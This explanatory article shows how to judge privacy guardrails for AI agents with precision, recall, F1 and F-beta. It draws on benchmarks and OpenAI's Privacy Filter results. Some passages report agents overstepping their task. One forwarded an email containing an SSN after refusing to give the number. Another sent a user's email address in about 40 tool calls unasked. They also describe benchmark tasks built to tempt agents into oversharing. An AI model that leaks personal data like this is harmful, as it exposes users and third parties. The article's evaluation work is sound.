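# Precision, recall and F1 in judging privacy guardrails for AI agents

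## What does a privacy guardrail do, and what are its two mistakes?

A privacy guardrail, or guard, sits between an AI agent and the people and systems the agent deals with. It checks what the agent is about to read, write or send, and stops or changes anything it classifies as improper to disclose. Developers compare guards using a few measures from statistics and information retrieval, chiefly precision, recall and F1, which combines the two. These measures depend on what counts as an improper disclosure.

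An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, forms or databases, to act on someone's behalf. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes a loop in which the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome, and repeats until it has finished the task. If a chatbot only answers questions, filtering its answers covers most of the risk of leaking private data. An agent also writes database queries, fills in the arguments of tool calls, saves notes to a memory that outlasts the session, and exchanges messages with other agents. Lahjouji and Colaco count each of these as a channel that can leak sensitive data, often without the user seeing the step.

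### Where a guard sits and what it can do

A developer can attach a guard at four points: the user's request, the data the agent reads, its tool calls, and its final message.

Checking only the request is an unreliable way to protect privacy, because requests that lead to a leak can look harmless. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents a test in which an agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email. When asked to forward the whole email, the agent sent it unredacted, including the number, a bank account and medical details. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 936 workplace tasks on synthetic data. None of the instructions explicitly asks for protected information, so a guardrail that read only the instructions would have had little reason to flag them. In one task, a recruiter asks for a candidate update for the hiring manager, and the agent adds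 the candidate's background-check record. Across the 12 agents tested, the share of tasks with a leak on a single attempt ranged from 32.5% to 94.4%. The researchers wrote the instructions to tempt agents into oversharing, so these rates are not estimates of how often agents leak information in everyday use.

Some guardrails restrict which data an agent can read, since an agent can't pass on a record it never received. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed, rule-based gate between a model and an organisation's document store. Before anything reaches the model, the gate checks the label on each document and the role and assignments of the person asking. It doesn't use the document's content or the wording of the request. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a looser version, AirGapAgent, in which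 one language model filters the user's data before a second model deals with third parties. But many tasks need sensitive data, and once an agent legitimately holds a medical record, a gate on reading can't control where the record goes next.

Data often leaks through an agent's tool calls. *"당신 이메일, 외부에 넘겼다" AI 정보 유출의 피해자가 됐다*, a first-person account in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews, describes one such leak. The writer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find research papers and download the free copies. After finishing, the agent reported that it had once put the writer's email address into a call to a paper-search service without being told to. The writer then checked the logs and found about 40 such calls. Some went to the databases OpenAlex and Crossref, which don't require an address (supplying one speeds up the request slightly). This is one person's reading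 of their own logs, but if the account is right, a guard on the final message would have acted too late, while a guard on tool calls would have had about 40 chances to block the address.

At any of these points a guard can allow the action, redact part of it, ask the user, or block it. The simplest way to score a guard is to count an action as flagged whenever the guard does anything other than allow it. This is a bit crude, because it treats a needless question, which takes the user a moment to answer, the same as a needless block, which may stop the whole task.

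### One sentence, two recipients

To decide what to flag, a guard needs some standard of what is proper. Much of the research on agents takes its standard from contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *Say Something Else* (2026) summarises it as a view of privacy that rests on whether a flow of information is appropriate to its social context, rather than on secrecy or control. Thornton and colleagues list the five parameters that describe a flow:

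- the data subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as consent or medical confidentiality

A flow is proper when all five fit the norms of the setting.

Suppose Maria has epilepsy and uses an assistant that can send email. She asks it to book an appointment with a neurologist, and it writes to the clinic, "Maria has epilepsy." Later she asks it to tell her employer that she will be away on Tuesday, and it includes the same sentence in that email. The data subject, the sender and the type of information are the same in both emails, but the recipient and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is shared) are different. The clinic receives the diagnosis in confidence to treat her, but Maria never agreed to any terms for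 sharing it with her employer. The email to the clinic is a permitted action even though it contains personal data. The email to the employer is a violation, which is a disclosure that breaks the norm or policy governing that situation.

A personal-data detector marks names, health conditions, account numbers and similar details in text, regardless of who receives it. Both emails contain the same sentence, so the detector gives the same result for each. Whatever its settings, it either flags both emails and holds up the appointment, or passes both and lets the employer learn the diagnosis.

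A guard that judges a disclosure in context can also use the recipient, the task and the norm. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* covers a form-filling assistant in which a language model first writes down who is involved, what kind of data is at stake and for what purpose, and then decides field by field what to share. *NeuroFilter* (2026) instead reads the model's internal activations, on the argument that a violation may not show in any single prompt or response. Both kinds of guard need a source for the norm. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents* describes its monitor AudAgent, which compares an agent's actions with a company's posted privacy policy or with the user's own preferences. AudAgent's developers say that policies full of phrases like "personal information" are too vague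 to check actions against.

The difference between the two kinds of guard probably matters a lot in practice. In tests by Guo and colleagues, agents leaked credit-card details 17.1% of the time on average and Social Security numbers 29.4% of the time, compared with 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. A detector can match a card number by its fixed format, but a preference has no such format and is usually harmless until it reaches the wrong person. So, at least on this benchmark, the leaks that agents are most prone to seem to be the hardest for a guard to detect from text alone.

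### The four outcomes

Every action is either a violation or permitted, and the guard either flags it or lets it through.

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Caught leak (true positive, TP) | Missed leak (false negative, FN) |
| Permitted action | False alarm (false positive, FP) | Cleared action (true negative, TN) |

A privacy guardrail can make two mistakes, missing a leak or raising a false alarm. Thornton and colleagues call these privacy violations and over-blocks, and point out that both break a norm under contextual integrity. An over-block does so when, for example, it keeps a clinic from receiving a diagnosis it should receive.

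Four fractions summarise the table:

| Measure | In words | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of violations that the guard flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Precision | Share of flagged actions that are violations | TP / (TP + FP) |
| False positive rate | Share of permitted actions that the guard flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Prevalence | Share of violations among all actions checked | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) |

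Recall and precision are easy to mix up because both have the number of caught leaks as their numerator. Recall divides it by the number of all leaks, and precision divides it by the number of all flags the guard raised. Prevalence describes the actions the guard checks, not the guard itself.

Thornton and colleagues tested language models on 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. HIPAA prohibits 20 of them, so prevalence was 9.3%. The best configuration decided 87.8% of cases correctly, while a guard that allowed everything would have been right 90.7% of the time. The best configuration permitted 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures, a recall of 45%. Assuming that the 87.8% covers all 214 decisions, it made about 26 errors, of which about 15 were false alarms. That gives a false positive rate of roughly 8% (15 of 194) and a precision of roughly 38% (9 of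 24). Accuracy is a bad way to grade a guard when most actions are permitted, because it doesn't show recall, precision or the false positive rate.

### Why neither mistake can be ignored

A missed leak usually can't be undone. The OhmyNews writer found no way to delete the address from the service that had received it. A case at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center shows what the clean-up can involve, although that leak came from an employee, who uploaded a spreadsheet of patient data to an unapproved public AI tool. According to CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach* (2026), the hospital had the employee delete the conversation and the file from the tool's history and asked the company behind the tool to delete its copy. Those steps can't establish that nobody else kept the data. The hospital also wrote to patients, offered them a year of credit monitoring and opened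 a call centre. The breach may have exposed the information of more than 3,100 people.

The harm from a false alarm is easier to overlook because no data gets out, but Maria is left without an appointment. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that redaction and similar edits, when strong enough to protect the data, can also break the task. Repeated false alarms also lead people to stop reading warnings, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. Users of privacy guards would probably react similarly, though this is an expectation, not a measured effect. Some would click through every question the guard asks, and others would switch it off. If so, false alarms eventually lead to missed leaks, because a guard that is switched off has a recall of zero.

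A guard can catch every leak by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, but it would be useless either way. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from a guard's recall without also seeing its precision or false positive rate.

### Moving the threshold

Many guards give each action a score, say between 0 and 1, and flag the action if its score is at or above a chosen threshold. Suppose a guard scores four actions. The email to Maria's employer gets 0.9, the email to her clinic 0.6, a background-check record on its way to a hiring manager 0.5, and an ordinary calendar invitation 0.1. The employer email and the background check are violations, and the other two are permitted.

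| Threshold | Actions flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/4 |

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the false positive rate. Any action that scores at least 0.8 also scores at least 0.55, so a lower threshold can add actions to the flagged set but can't remove any. Each added violation raises recall and each added permitted action raises the false positive rate, because their denominators, the total numbers of violations and permitted actions in the test set, don't change. Precision can rise or fall, because its denominator is the number of flagged actions, which grows as actions are added. In the table, precision drops, recovers and drops again.

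The rule holds for one guard with fixed scores. A different guard that better separates the two kinds of action can both catch more leaks and raise fewer false alarms. Scores from a language model can also vary between runs. When Thornton and colleagues had models label the same documents five times with an identical request, between 13 and 124 of 2,520 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration.

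A guard's operating point is its recall and false positive rate at the chosen threshold. A rule-based gate without a score has only one operating point, while a guard with a score has many, so someone has to choose among them. A common shortcut is to pick the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

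## What does F1 measure, and what does it hide?

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of 1/P and 1/R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The sum of 1/P and 1/R is (2TP + FP + FN) / TP, which gives the same measure in counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 ranges from 0, when a guard catches no leaks, to 1, when it catches every leak without a false alarm.

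### Where the formula comes from

F1 comes from information retrieval, the field behind search engines. In the 1979 textbook *Information Retrieval*, van Rijsbergen compared two sets, the documents relevant to a query and the documents a system returns. He divided the number of documents that are in only one of the sets by the sum of the two sets' sizes. The result, which he called E, is 0 when the sets match perfectly, and F1 is 1 − E. For a guard, the two sets are the violations and the flagged actions, and the mismatches are missed violations and false alarms.

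The F in F1 seems to be an accident. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the name to a 1992 conference on extracting information from text, and repeats an anecdote that someone there mistook a different function called F in van Rijsbergen's book for this measure.

An ordinary average of precision and recall would be easy to inflate. A search engine that returns its whole collection has a recall of 100%, so its average is at least 50% even if almost none of the results are relevant. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) gives the example of a collection in which one document in 10,000 is relevant. Returning all of it gives a harmonic mean of 0.02%, because the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers when they are far apart.

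Van Rijsbergen also based his choice of the harmonic mean on what he called decreasing marginal effectiveness. He assumed that a user might give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but wouldn't make the same trade again. The harmonic mean fits this assumption, but Christen and colleagues point out that the geometric mean (the square root of P times R) does too. The assumption therefore rules out some averages but isn't enough to select the harmonic mean.

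### Two guards with the same F1

Suppose a developer tests two guards on the same 1,000 actions, of which 200 are violations and 800 are permitted.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught leaks (TP) | 190 | 140 |
| Missed leaks (FN) | 10 | 60 |
| False alarms (FP) | 85 | 10 |
| Cleared actions (TN) | 715 | 790 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| False positive rate | 10.6% | 1.3% |
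| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both scores are exactly 0.80 (380/475 for Guard A and 280/350 for Guard B), but the guards would behave very differently in use. Guard B lets through six times as many leaks as Guard A. Guard A holds up 85 legitimate actions, such as Maria's email to her clinic, compared with 10 for Guard B.

Christen and colleagues give a similar example with 300 positive cases out of 1,000. One classifier has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, another has a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933, and both have an F1 of 0.769. They conclude that nobody should report F1 without precision and recall beside it.

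The F1 formula doesn't include the count of cleared actions (TN). Suppose the developer adds 9,000 calendar invitations to the test and both guards correctly allow them all. Guard A's false positive rate falls from 10.6% to 0.9%, but its F1 stays at 0.80. Its F1 would also be 0.80 if the test contained only the 200 violations and the 85 permitted actions that Guard A flags, even though its false positive rate would then be 100%.

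Ignoring true negatives made sense for search engines, because users don't care how many irrelevant pages a search leaves out. Christen and colleagues contrast this with cancer screening, where healthy people care a great deal whether the test correctly clears them. A privacy guard is closer to the screening test, because each action it correctly clears is work the user wanted done.

### The price of a missed leak

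F1 implies a rate of exchange between missed leaks and false alarms. Call the number of violations in the test set V. Since V = TP + FN, the formula becomes F = 2TP / (V + TP + FP), where F is the F1 score. Solving for the false alarms gives:

FP = ((2 − F) / F) × TP − V

V is the same for every guard on the same test, so a guard that catches one more leak can raise (2 − F)/F more false alarms and keep the same F1. At an F1 of 0.80, one missed leak therefore counts as much as 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, false alarms. Guard A catches 50 more leaks than Guard B and raises 75 more false alarms, which is 1.5 for each extra leak caught, so the two guards have the same F1.

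| F1 | False alarms that offset one missed leak |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 1.00 | 1 |

No deployer chose these weights. If a guard misses the email to Maria's employer, the employer learns about her epilepsy, and that can't be undone. A false alarm might only require her to answer a question. She might accept 50 such questions to prevent that one email, while a company whose agents mostly book meeting rooms might accept only one. Neither would change that number because of the guard's current score, but under F1 a missed leak counts for fewer false alarms as the guard improves. Guard A is better for anyone who thinks a missed leak is worse than 1.5 false alarms, and Guard B is better for anyone who thinks it is less bad than that.

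The same weighting of caught leaks against false alarms sets the threshold when a developer chooses the one with the highest F1. Suppose the guard's scores are accurate probabilities, so that 40% of the actions scored 0.4 really are violations. Flagging one more action with score q adds, on average, q caught leaks and 1 − q false alarms. This raises F1 only if q × (2 − F)/F is greater than 1 − q, which simplifies to q > F/2. So if the best F1 the guard can reach is 0.80, the best threshold is 0.40, and if it is 0.50, the best threshold is 0.25. Choosing thresholds this way makes weak guards flag actions at lower scores than strong ones, and it never puts the threshold above 0.5, even where a false alarm would do more harm than a leak.

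### Weighting one mistake more heavily

F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight, β:

F-beta = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R) = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. Guard A scores clearly higher on F2 (β = 2), while Guard B scores clearly higher on F0.5 (β = 0.5).

| Measure | Guard A | Guard B | False alarms that offset one missed leak, at a score of 0.80 |
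|---|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| F2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 5.25 |

The last column comes from repeating the derivation above with β included, which makes one missed leak count as (1 + β² − F)/F false alarms. This number falls to β² only when the score reaches 1, so F2 counts a missed leak as at least four false alarms. The 2 in F2 is β, which van Rijsbergen described as how many times more importance a user attaches to recall than to precision. He defined importance through the ratio of precision to recall at which a user would trade a gain in one for an equal loss in the other, not through how many false alarms a user would accept to avoid a missed leak.

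F-beta requires the developer to state a preference between precision and recall, but the relative weight of false positives and false negatives still changes with the score. In practice, most papers that apply F-beta to imbalanced data leave β at 1, according to a 2016 survey cited by Christen and colleagues.

### What a guard that flags everything scores

A guard that flags every action has a recall of 1. Its precision equals the prevalence p, the share of all actions that are violations, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.667 on a balanced test set, where half the actions are violations, and 0.333 at 20% prevalence, as in the test of Guards A and B. At the 9.3% prevalence of the HIPAA cases, it would be 0.17.

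A guard that flags nothing always has an F1 of 0. A guard that flags everything is also useless, but on a balanced test its F1 is about 0.67, a score that doesn't look useless.

F1 can reward a system for always guessing the most common label. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) gives an example from software that labels words as nouns or verbs. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a system that always answers "noun" has a recall of 100%, a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.95. Powers reports that researchers commonly raised a system's F-score by making it guess like this instead of using the context, so a better system could end up with a worse score.

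The same baseline changes how some published guardrail results look. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrail models on *GUARDSET-X*, also called Poly-Guard, a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples from eight domains. The examples are statements, requests and conversations, not actions by agents, and most concern harms other than privacy. The researchers took rules from over 150 policy documents and had a language model write examples that break each rule, then a safe counterpart on the same topic for each example. Safe and unsafe examples are therefore balanced, and flagging everything would score an F1 of 0.667.

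Of the 19 guards, 18 scored below 0.667 on the examples based on the EU AI Act, and 14 did on those based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. All 19 scored below 0.667 on code generation, where the highest score was 0.640, from the 5B version of IBM's Granite Guardian.

Granite Guardian is still more usable than a guard that blocks everything, even though its F1 is lower. Its recall on code generation was 0.509, which together with its F1 implies a false positive rate of roughly 10% on a balanced set. A developer could deploy a guard that catches half the violations and rarely interferes, but not one that stops all work. An F1 near 0.667 on a balanced set is ambiguous, because a guard can reach it by flagging everything or by catching exactly half the violations with no false alarms. Readers need the recall or the false positive rate to tell which happened. LLM Guard, which ran on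 OpenAI's GPT-4o in this test, had an F1 of 0.508 on the EU AI Act examples. Its recall was 0.584, so it can't have been flagging nearly everything across that domain.

Random flagging also scores well. If a guard flags a random share q of all actions, and a share p of actions are violations, its recall is q and its precision is p, so its F1 is 2pq/(p + q). On a balanced set, flagging 48% of actions at random gives an F1 of 0.49. Kang and colleagues report that the 1B version of Meta's LlamaGuard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8B version (0.485 against 0.423), and take this as evidence that larger guards aren't always better. But the 1B model's average recall was about 0.48, and its F1 and recall in each domain imply a precision between 0.48 and 0.50, which is almost exactly what random flagging would produce on a balanced set. The 8B model was also a poor guard, missing most violations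 in several domains, but the comparison provides little evidence about whether size helps.

### Averages over categories and agents

Benchmarks usually cover several kinds of data or several agents, and two ways of combining the results are common. A micro average adds up the caught leaks, missed leaks and false alarms from all categories and computes F1 once from the totals. A macro average computes F1 for each category separately and then takes the mean.

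A micro average mostly reflects the largest categories. Suppose 10 of the 200 violations in the test of Guard A involve medical information, and these are the 10 leaks it misses. Its micro-averaged F1 is still 0.80, although it caught no medical leaks. A macro average gives every category equal weight, so the medical failure lowers the score more, but high scores in the other categories can still hide it. For example, nine categories with an F1 of 0.89 and one with an F1 of zero also average 0.80.

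LlamaGuard 4's mean F1 over the eight domains of Poly-Guard works out to about 0.47, which looks mediocre but usable. That average hides large gaps between domains. In cybersecurity, the model's F1 was 0.835 and its recall was 75.9%, but on the GDPR examples its F1 was 0.060 and it caught 3.4% of violations. The GDPR result is probably the most relevant one in the table for a buyer who wants a privacy guard.

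Averages sometimes show signs of a problem. Google's ShieldGemma (2B) had an F1 of 0.268 and a recall of 0.400 in cybersecurity. On a balanced set, F1 equals 2R / (1 + R + FPR), where R is recall and FPR is the false positive rate. Neither R nor FPR can exceed 1, so F1 can't be lower than two-thirds of recall. It reaches that minimum only if the guard flags everything or catches nothing, and 0.268 is almost exactly two-thirds of 0.400. The published figures appear to be averages over balanced categories. If so, ShieldGemma must have flagged nearly everything in about 40% of the categories and caught almost nothing in the others, so neither average describes how it behaved in any single category.

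An F1 score averaged over agents is also hard to interpret, because agents leak at different rates. If a guard were scored on whole AgentCIScope tasks, flagging every task would give an F1 of 0.49 for the agent that leaked least often and 0.97 for the one that leaked most often. An F1 of 0.80 would therefore be much better than flagging everything for the first agent, but worse for the second.

"Macro F1" is ambiguous. Suppose a guard has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2 in one category, and the reverse in another. Its F1 is 0.33 in each, so averaging the two F1 scores gives 0.33. Averaging precision and recall first gives 0.6 for both, and therefore an F1 of 0.6. The researcher also has to choose a value for F1 when a category contains no violations and the guard correctly flags nothing, because the formula then gives 0/0.

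*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* reports an informal survey of dozens of articles that used cross-validation, which means splitting the data into parts and testing on each part in turn. The articles computed F1 in different ways, and most didn't say which. Powers objects to averaging F1 at all, because F1 isn't a share of any countable group of actions, whereas a properly weighted average of recall is still a share of violations and a properly weighted average of precision is still a share of flags.

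### How far the criticism goes

Some published criticism of F1 is that it is hard to interpret. Christen and colleagues compare it to a student's grade point average, a useful summary that doesn't correspond to any directly observable property. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) proposes a replacement, F-star, which equals F/(2 − F), or TP / (TP + FP + FN). Of all the actions that were violations, were flagged, or both, F-star is the share that were caught leaks. That is 190 of 285 for Guard A and 140 of 210 for Guard B, so both score 0.667. F-star is easier to explain than F1, but it always ranks guards in the same order, so it can't separate A from B either. Its inverse, 1.5, is the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed leak at this score, as in the earlier table.

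Hand and Christen make a more serious criticism in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, a paper about matching records of the same person across databases. They show that F1 is also an ordinary weighted average of recall and precision, in which recall has the weight V / (V + number of flags). That weight is 200/475, or 42%, for Guard A and 200/350, or 57%, for Guard B. So the importance of recall depends on the guard being judged, which Hand and Christen liken to measuring one person in centimetres and another in inches. They propose setting the thresholds so that every guard flags the same number of actions, for instance as many as there are violations.

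I think this objection is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how one writes the formula. In the harmonic form, precision and recall have equal weight for every guard. In terms of counted errors, F1 trades one kind of error for the other at the same rate, 1.5, for Guards A and B, because they have the same F1. But that rate changes as F1 changes, however one writes the formula, and that is enough to make F1 a poor guide to what a deployer wants. The remedy also needs guards that produce scores, and Kang and colleagues note that several commercial guards return only a verdict.

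Powers mainly objects that F1 doesn't correct for chance, and *Evaluation* (2020) makes the same point about precision and recall. Powers prefers measures such as informedness, which for two classes is recall minus the false positive rate. This clearly improves on F1, because flagging everything and flagging at random both score 0. On informedness, Guard A scores 0.84 and Guard B 0.69. Like F1, though, informedness weighs missed leaks against false alarms in a ratio that no deployer chose. The ratio comes from the make-up of the test set. With 200 violations and 800 permitted actions, a missed leak lowers informedness by 1/200 and a false alarm by 1/800, so one missed leak counts as much as four false alarms.

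The case for F1 is mostly that it improves on accuracy. A guard that flags nothing can have high accuracy, as on the HIPAA cases, but its F1 is 0. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) makes the general point that F1 balances performance on the rare and common classes better than the error rate does. When violations are rare, a guard that flags too little has low recall and one that flags too much has low precision. Either mistake keeps F1 low, because the harmonic mean is pulled toward the lower of the two. This protection is weaker on balanced test sets, where a guard that flags everything still gets an F1 of 0.667.

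F1 also doesn't depend on the number of correctly allowed actions, which can be an advantage with agents. That number is much less clear than the number of caught leaks or false alarms, which are fairly easy to define. When an agent books an appointment, for example, the permitted actions could be every message, every tool call or every field in a form. Each choice gives a different accuracy and false positive rate, but F1 stays the same as long as the numbers of caught leaks, missed leaks and false alarms do.

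Powers accepts that F1 is not unreasonable for someone interested in only one class. Christen and colleagues set a stricter condition, that mistakes on the other class must be irrelevant to the problem, and a privacy guard doesn't meet it. Publishing precision, recall and the number of violations alongside F1 recovers much of what it hides. For example, with 200 violations, a recall of 0.95 means the guard caught 190 leaks, and a precision of 0.69 means it raised about 275 flags, of which about 85 were false alarms.

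## How do personal-data detectors divide their errors?

A personal-data detector judges text instead of actions, but it can make the same two kinds of mistake as any guard. It can miss personal data or mark ordinary text as personal. Its recall is the share of labelled personal data that it marks, and its precision is the share of marked text that the labels count as personal data.

OpenAI released Privacy Filter as a free download in April 2026 and published unusually detailed results for it. OpenAI (2026) described its design and tests in a model card, a document that developers publish alongside a model. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) repeated the results in an August edition, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*.

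### How the filter marks text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, Privacy Filter estimates the probability of each of 33 labels. One label is "background", for ordinary text. The other 32 combine eight types of data with four positions. The types are private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The positions are the beginning, middle or end of a span (a continuous stretch of personal data), or the whole of a one-token span. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", "Ben" should get the label for the beginning of a name and "Morgan" the label for the end of one.

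Choosing the most probable label for each token separately could produce impossible sequences, such as the beginning of a name followed directly by background. The filter therefore uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the highest-scoring sequence. A sequence's score is the sum of the scores for its labels and for each step from one label to the next, and the filter excludes sequences with impossible steps.

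Users can adjust six settings that change the scores for staying in background, starting a span, continuing it, ending it, or going straight from one span into another. Raising the score for starting a span makes the filter mark more text, which tends to raise recall and lower precision.

Raising the filter's score for starting a span works much like lowering a threshold. Suppose a message is the single word "Charlie", and the filter gives it a 40% probability of being a private name and 60% of being background. With no adjustment, the filter leaves the word unmasked. Adding 0.5 to the logarithmic score for starting a span lowers the probability needed from 50% to 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 38%, so the filter now masks it. OpenAI measured precision, recall, F1 and F2 on held-out data to choose such settings, but doesn't state which measure determined the default.

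The filter accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but a clue more than 1,024 tokens away from a token can't affect that token's label scores, because each of the filter's eight layers connects a token only to the 128 tokens on either side. OpenAI tested messages that announce early on that "marigold" will stand for an account number and give the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the two grew, which OpenAI attributes to a lack of such examples in training. Missing distant clues is a weakness for agents, whose working context often runs to many thousands of tokens.

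### Results on three datasets

OpenAI tested the filter on three datasets. PII-Masking-300k is a large set of synthetic texts in six languages, and OpenAI didn't train on any of it. CredData contains program code in which developers left passwords and keys. SPY contains synthetic medical consultations and legal questions. The last two columns convert the published token scores into errors per 1,000 tokens of labelled personal data.

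| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed tokens | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 20 | 63 |
| CredData | 0.747 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 35 | 327 |
| SPY, before fine-tuning | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 | 205 | 1,125 |
| SPY, after training on 10% of it | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 | 40 | 37 |

Before fine-tuning, there are between three and nine false alarms for every miss in all three tests. Recall is almost the same on PII-Masking-300k and CredData, so CredData's lower F1 comes almost entirely from false alarms.

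OpenAI attributes the low precision on SPY to a narrower definition of whose data counts. SPY labels only information about the person asking the question. If a patient also gives her sister's name and phone number, the filter marks both, and both count as false alarms. A hospital that wants to protect relatives too would count the same marks as correct. Training on 1% of SPY's training data raised F1 to 0.879, which fits this explanation, because a few examples can teach a labelling convention. They can also teach the quirks of synthetic text, so the gain might not carry over to real consultations. Some models also learn the convention less easily than others. XLM-RoBERTa, an older language model, reached an F1 of only 0.477 on the medical part of SPY after training on 3,592 examples (Uppala, 2026, in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*).

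OpenAI also reports a corrected result for PII-Masking-300k. It had already used fixed rules to remove clearly wrong labels, such as those on the word "Unknown". It then used GPT-5.4 to review each span that the filter had marked but the dataset hadn't. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of these spans as personal data, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 they checked. Excluding the roughly 10,000 spans raised precision to 0.968 and F1 to 0.974, while recall barely changed, at 0.981.

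The review probably removed real labelling errors, but it could only improve the filter's score, because it covered only apparent false alarms. Any personal data that both the dataset and the filter missed remained uncounted, so the true recall may be lower. OpenAI tried a similar review of apparent misses, but dropped it because the model agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time. In its announcement, OpenAI claims state-of-the-art performance on the corrected benchmark, but the model card gives no corrected score for any other detector. A fair comparison would require reviewing the other detectors' apparent false alarms in the same way.

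### Counting tokens or whole spans

On CredData, the filter's F1 falls from 0.842 when scored by token to 0.617 when it has to match whole spans exactly. Suppose a password has ten tokens and the filter marks only nine of them. Scored by token, recall is 0.9, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.95. Scored by exact span, F1 is 0, because the marked span doesn't match the labelled one, so it counts as a false alarm and the password counts as missed. The difference is smaller on PII-Masking-300k, where F1 is 0.960 by token and 0.926 by span.

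Exact matching penalises the filter as heavily for masking a comma after a name as for leaving part of a password visible, so it isn't necessarily the better measure of privacy. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) used the opposite extreme for hospital notes, counting a span as found if the detector marked any part of it. Under that rule, masking "Ben" and leaving "Morgan" visible is a success. Token recall comes closer to measuring how much of the personal data someone can still read, which is what matters in a leak. But it treats all tokens alike, even though the last digits of a phone number can matter more than the country code.

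### What the overall score hides

OpenAI also tested how much the filter relies on clues to the type of data. It generated about 1,200 simple English examples for each of three conditions. The clue comes before the value in the first condition, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571", after the value in the second, and is missing in the third. The table shows recall.

| Type of data | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
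|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Private name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Secret | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

Some misses are reasonable when the surrounding text gives no clue, since a bare "442 222 47571" could be a part number. That ambiguity doesn't excuse the result for addresses, because the filter missed more than half of them even when the sentence identified them as addresses.

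The filter's balance of misses and false alarms also varies greatly by data type. When a clue came before the value, its precision was 0.989 for addresses and 0.894 for account numbers. For every 1,000 labelled items of each type, it would miss about 586 addresses and raise about 5 false alarms, but miss no account numbers and raise about 119 false alarms. Adjusting the settings to fix one of these problems would probably make the other worse, because the six settings OpenAI describes apply to spans of every type.

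Agents often send data in named fields, such as a "phone" field followed by the number. A guard that passes only the value to the detector leaves out the field's name, which could help the detector recognize the value. Including the name would probably work better. This is an inference from OpenAI's tests on simple sentences, and OpenAI did not test it on tool calls.

Results by language depend heavily on the test. On PII-Masking-300k, recall ranged from 0.937 in Dutch to 0.969 in French, and precision from 0.886 in Italian to 0.905 in English. These figures appear to be for whole spans, since their mean F1 matches the span score of 0.926. On synthetic texts in 13 other languages, F1 ranged from 0.758 in Hausa to 0.933 in Portuguese.

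OpenAI also ran the test with a clue before the value in 11 other languages. Recall ranged from 0.715 in Turkish to 0.821 in Korean. Korean also had by far the lowest precision, 0.651, so judging performance in a language by recall alone would be misleading. English recall is 0.956 in the table by language but 0.863 in the table by data type, for what appears to be the same 1,181 examples. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, so comparisons within either table are safer than comparisons between them.

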